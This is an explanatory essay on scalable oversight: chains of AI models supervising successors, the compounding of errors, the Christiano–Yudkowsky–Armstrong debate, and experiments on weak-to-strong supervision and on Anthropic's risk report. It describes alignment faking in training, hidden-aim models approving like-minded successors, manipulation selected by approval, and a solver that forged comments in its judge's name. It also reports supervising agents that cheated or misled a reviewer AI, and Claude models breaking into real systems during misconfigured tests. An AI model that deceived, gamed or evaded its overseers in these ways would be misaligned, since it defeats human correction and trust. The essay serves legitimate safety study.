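The conclusion follows if both premises are true. People can at least examine $A_0$, which may be weak enough to check thoroughly. The claim that each round preserves trustworthiness is harder to support, because it has to hold for systems that don't exist yet and that nobody will be able to check unaided. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would build up from one level to the next.

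A proof by induction also fails if a step works only nearly every time. Suppose each round has a 98% chance of preserving trustworthiness, independently of the others. The chance that 20 rounds all succeed is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

If each round of supervision independently has a 98% chance of succeeding, the chance that all 100 rounds of a chain succeed is 13%. For a 95% chance that a chain of 20 rounds succeeds, developers would need each round to succeed about 99.7% of the time. Halving the size of each step doubles the number of steps, so it helps only if it cuts the risk per step by more than half.

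### What error correction would change

If a separate check at each round catches nine out of ten failures and developers fix what it finds, the risk per round falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance that all 20 rounds succeed rises from 67% to 96%. Christiano had a similar idea, reliability amplification, in which several copies of an AI system that are each right 80% of the time combine their answers into one that is almost always right.

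Both remedies work only if the models make different errors. A checker misses any flaw it shares with the model it checks, and models that one company trains on similar data probably share many flaws. However, if rounds tend to succeed or fail together, the chain's chance of success is higher than 67%, because success in one round makes success in the others more likely.

Trustworthiness may also erode gradually instead of failing all at once. Let $d_n$ be how far system $n$ has drifted from what people want, $e$ the new drift added in each round, and $r$ the fraction of the old drift that carries over:

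$$d_{n+1} = r\,d_n + e$$

If each round adds two points of drift and later rounds correct none of it ($r = 1$), the total after 20 rounds is 40 points. If each round also removes half of the drift it inherits ($r = 0.5$), the total never exceeds four points, however long the chain. If each round instead magnifies inherited drift by 5% ($r = 1.05$), the total reaches 66 points after 20 rounds. So whether a long chain is safe depends less on how small the errors are than on whether later systems tend to correct them.

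Christiano in effect hoped that $r$ is below 1. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* concedes that if one well-meaning assistant delegates to another, and so on through a hundred layers, the last one will probably have a badly distorted idea of what the user wants. Christiano therefore wants each system to pass on an attitude he calls corrigibility, which is meant to be simpler than the user's values. A corrigible assistant is extremely cautious about whether it is really helping, and asks when it is unsure what its overseer would approve of. Christiano suspected that this attitude has a simple core that people could teach, and that a sufficiently corrigible system would want to become more corrigible. These were intuitions, and he said he would be far more pessimistic about the whole approach if they were wrong.

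### Good parts and bad wholes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in 2018 that a system made of safe parts need not be safe. In the extreme case, decent people who only follow rules run a program they don't understand, and their decency has no influence on what it does. Yudkowsky asked Christiano to consider workers who each have one day, starting with only arithmetic and learning algebra by the evening. Together they must invent an advanced, calculus-based way of training neural networks. Yudkowsky argued that if they succeed, they will have done so by operating a machine they don't understand, and they won't be able to tell whether its inventions serve good or bad ends.

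Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on a system being good just because its parts were. He thought a system goes wrong when something in its training or operation selects for behavior nobody wanted. He hoped to start with weak agents free of such selection pressure, combine them without adding any, and repeat the process. He granted that well-meaning agents can still carry out a harmful search together. In the FAQ's example, one group of agents is asked to raise YouTube's revenue and proposes raising the number of views. Another group then raises that number by counting every view three times. Christiano thought the disagreement was really about whether hard thinking can be divided, and wanted to settle it by experiment.

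Yudkowsky liked the plan's use of imitation. An exact imitation of a good person would be as safe as that person, which isn't true of a system trained to win the person's approval. But imitating someone exactly may be harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats a historical Go master than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from the master's. An inexact imitation can also do things nobody asked for. A test can show that a program solves a Rubik's Cube without revealing that it also makes the computer's memory transmit phone signals.

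Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and said his approach didn't depend on it. He relied instead on overseers that can understand why a model acts as it does, and on training methods that rule out rare but disastrous behavior. Nobody knew how to produce either, and he wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

The plan gives the overseer an advantage, because a person and several copies of a model should together be more capable than the next model. The overseer can therefore audit the next model's reasoning at random and penalize any subversion severely, much as tax authorities deter fraud without checking every return. This works only if the overseer can recognize subversion during an audit.

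### Safe because weak

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised another objection, that a system may behave well only because it lacks the power to do anything else. For example, a spam filter is harmless while it has no influence over which messages people send and receive. Evidence that $A_n$ is safe at its own tasks is therefore weak evidence that $A_{n+1}$ is safe, since $A_{n+1}$ has harder tasks and more options. One reader of Armstrong's argument imagined an AI that uses one watt of power and whose successors each use ten times as much as the last. Nobody would object to the first few generations, but the tenth successor would use ten gigawatts, about as much as ten nuclear reactors produce.

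Christiano answered with a stricter definition, under which a trustworthy system must act well and also judge its successor in a way that keeps the successor trustworthy. The successor must then do the same for the system after it, and so on. Armstrong accepted that induction works with this definition but found it much less intuitive. The definition also puts most of the difficulty at the start of the chain, because people would have to establish that the first system will judge well, and will produce successors that judge well, at levels of ability they have never seen.

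Armstrong also described how a chain could select for manipulation without anyone intending it. Suppose the person asks several copies of a model for a plan and stops as soon as one appeals to them. The next model learns from the chosen plans. After a few rounds, the models will be very good at quickly producing plans that appeal to this person, whether or not the plans are good. This is a serious problem for Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, in which he assumed that developers could combine agents without creating pressure toward manipulation. DeepMind's unopposed solver, which learned to write comments in its judge's name, shows how quickly a model can find such a shortcut when training rewards approval.

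### A good score for the wrong reason

Even a judge who never made a mistake would not remove every danger. Training rewards a model's behavior, and different goals can lead to the same behavior. Suppose that in every city used for training, the transit plan with the most riders is also the one that serves poor districts best. A model whose only goal is ridership and a model whose goal is to serve poor districts will propose the same plans and earn the same rewards. They will propose different plans in the first city where the two goals conflict.

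Hubinger's 2020 overview of 11 safety proposals evaluates each on whether its training goal is a good one, which researchers call outer alignment, and separately on whether the trained model actually adopts that goal, which they call inner alignment. Amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate mainly address outer alignment by improving the judgments used in training. In the worst case for inner alignment, a model understands that it is in training and gives answers people approve of so that training won't change it, while it waits for a chance to pursue a different goal. Better judgments wouldn't expose this model, because its answers are good. Hubinger therefore combined the proposals with other techniques, such as tools for inspecting what happens inside a model.

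When Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, they stated that it doesn't address robustness, meaning whether a model still behaves well in unfamiliar situations or on inputs designed to fool it.

A model with a hidden aim does more damage in a chain of supervisors than on its own, because it helps judge its successor. It could approve a successor that shares its aim and reject one that doesn't, and every score from then on would look normal. Only a check from outside the chain could then correct the error.

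### Weak supervisors and strong students

An early critique, *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, criticized Christiano's scheme for resting on plausibility arguments, which are hard to act on. Christiano wanted an argument from plausible empirical assumptions, each backed by very good evidence, but didn't expect a formal proof. The first large body of evidence on stronger models learning from weaker ones came from OpenAI five years after the main proposals.

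Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small language model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. The models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

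The large model almost always did better than the small one that taught it. The table shows the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered, and the effect of using a short chain, in which the small model taught a medium one, which taught a larger one, and so on up to the largest.

| Task | Gap recovered with direct training | Effect of intermediate models |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with the weakest supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Small improvement |
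| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Clear improvement, especially for large students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | None |

The chess result supports taking several small steps instead of one large one. But the last row matters most for supervision, because a reward model's job is to predict people's preferences, and the chain didn't help with that task at all. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models and that simple chains wouldn't be enough to fix this.

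A student can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a lot from its general training, and the teacher's labels mostly indicate which of its abilities to use. Larger students were less likely than smaller ones to copy their teacher's mistakes. But when the gap between student and teacher was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once, as it began to fit the teacher's errors.

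The most effective remedy on the language questions was to reward the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method is good for drawing out a model's existing knowledge, but it would be a poor way to correct a model's goals because it strengthens the inclinations the student already has.

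The researchers gave two reasons their test was probably too easy. Their models had already been trained on large amounts of human writing, which includes human-level answers, before the weak model taught them anything. Superhuman answers won't be in the training data in the same way. Future models may also be much better at predicting human errors than the models in the test were at predicting a small model's errors, which would make them more likely to copy those errors.

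Later work has brought modest gains. In a follow-up, the research group EleutherAI tried a range of methods, but only a version of the confidence reward showed possible signs of consistent improvement. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024) combined several weak supervisors in *EnsemW2S*, training each to make up for the mistakes of the ones before. This improved the student's performance by up to 3.2% on questions like those in training, and by somewhat less on harder ones.

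### How many steps to take

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* turns the induction argument into a calculation. Its researchers treat oversight as a contest and give each side a rating, as in chess. If the overseer's rating is $E_o$ and the rating of the system it oversees is $E_s$, the overseer succeeds with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_s - E_o)/400}}$$

With equal ratings the chance is 50%. An overseer 400 points behind succeeds 9% of the time.

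These ratings measure skill in one role, such as judging debates. The researchers used models' ratings on Chatbot Arena to measure general ability, and assumed a simple relationship between the two. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the role at all. Above it, skill rises in a straight line until there is nothing left to gain, as when two players have both mastered tic-tac-toe. In debates on TruthfulQA, general ability helped judges but not debaters. The results were similar on two of the other three sets of questions, and on the last set, general ability made little difference to judges or debaters.

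A chain can cover a large gap by dividing it into equal steps. The system that passes one step oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. The following figures come from putting invented ratings into the formula, with a gap of 800 points in general ability and skill rising one point for each point of general ability.

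| Number of steps | Overseer and overseen equally skilled at equal ability | Overseer has a 600-point advantage at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 68% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 61% |

In the right-hand column, dividing the gap into four steps nearly triples the chance of success. Beyond four steps, the chance falls because the extra opportunities to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. In the left-hand column, every added step lowers the chance of success. More generally, the study found that a chain helps when overseeing is easier than evading oversight at equal ability, and that a single step is best otherwise.

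The researchers then used their measured ratings to estimate the chance of success with a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three contests in the study. But a judge who picks a side in a debate by flipping a coin is right half the time, so a debate chain of this kind would do barely better than chance.

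This estimate is discouraging for plain debate, but the researchers tested only single steps and calculated the result for a whole chain by assuming that steps succeed or fail independently. They note that errors could instead compound or partly cancel. Their models deceived because a prompt told them to, and had no training in deception. Each judge in the debates worked alone, whereas in Christiano's design a person and several copies of a model oversee the next model together. Neither this study nor OpenAI's tested whether that combination stays ahead of the model it oversees.

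### One model trains the next

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a single link of such a chain on a commercial model. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on an index of general capability, and Opus 4.8 scored 158. The early version had received some initial training in good behavior but not most of what Anthropic normally adds.

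Sonnet 5 could write training data but not invent new training methods. It aimed to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery, as measured by an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations. The researchers rejected any attempt that made one of the ten significantly worse, or that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested or to refuse harmless requests. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version closed 65% of the gap between the early model's score and a perfect one, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, closes 72%.

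This is the most practical evidence so far that a model can help to align a stronger one. But it covers only one step, with a very small gap in ability between the two models, and the audit could score only the ten problems it was built to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that a new or rare kind of failure has no benchmark, so an AI researcher has no score to improve. They also didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

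The supervisors sometimes misbehaved too. In the main experiments, where agents running on Opus 4.8 trained much smaller models, the team caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, but eight tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the cheating affected the reported methods. The team cautions that its agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

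### Models that review other models

Developers already depend on AI to inspect what AI systems have done, because there is too much for people to read. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during misconfigured security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

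An earlier and much smaller search by AI agents had found only three of the four because the agents did not search a batch of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic's staff noticed the batch in August because they were gathering material for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, to review.

A form of the induction argument now appears in company safety documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in its newer ones. It also relies on direct tests of the new models and on experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, and it includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. One limitation it states is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which was the core of Armstrong's objection.

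In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July. Barnes had earlier run the physics debates at OpenAI. The reviewers attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight because they had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report.

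Limited capability is a good reason to trust a particular model, but that reason doesn't carry over to later models in a chain meant to produce more capable ones. It may also not hold for long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private data, again agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.
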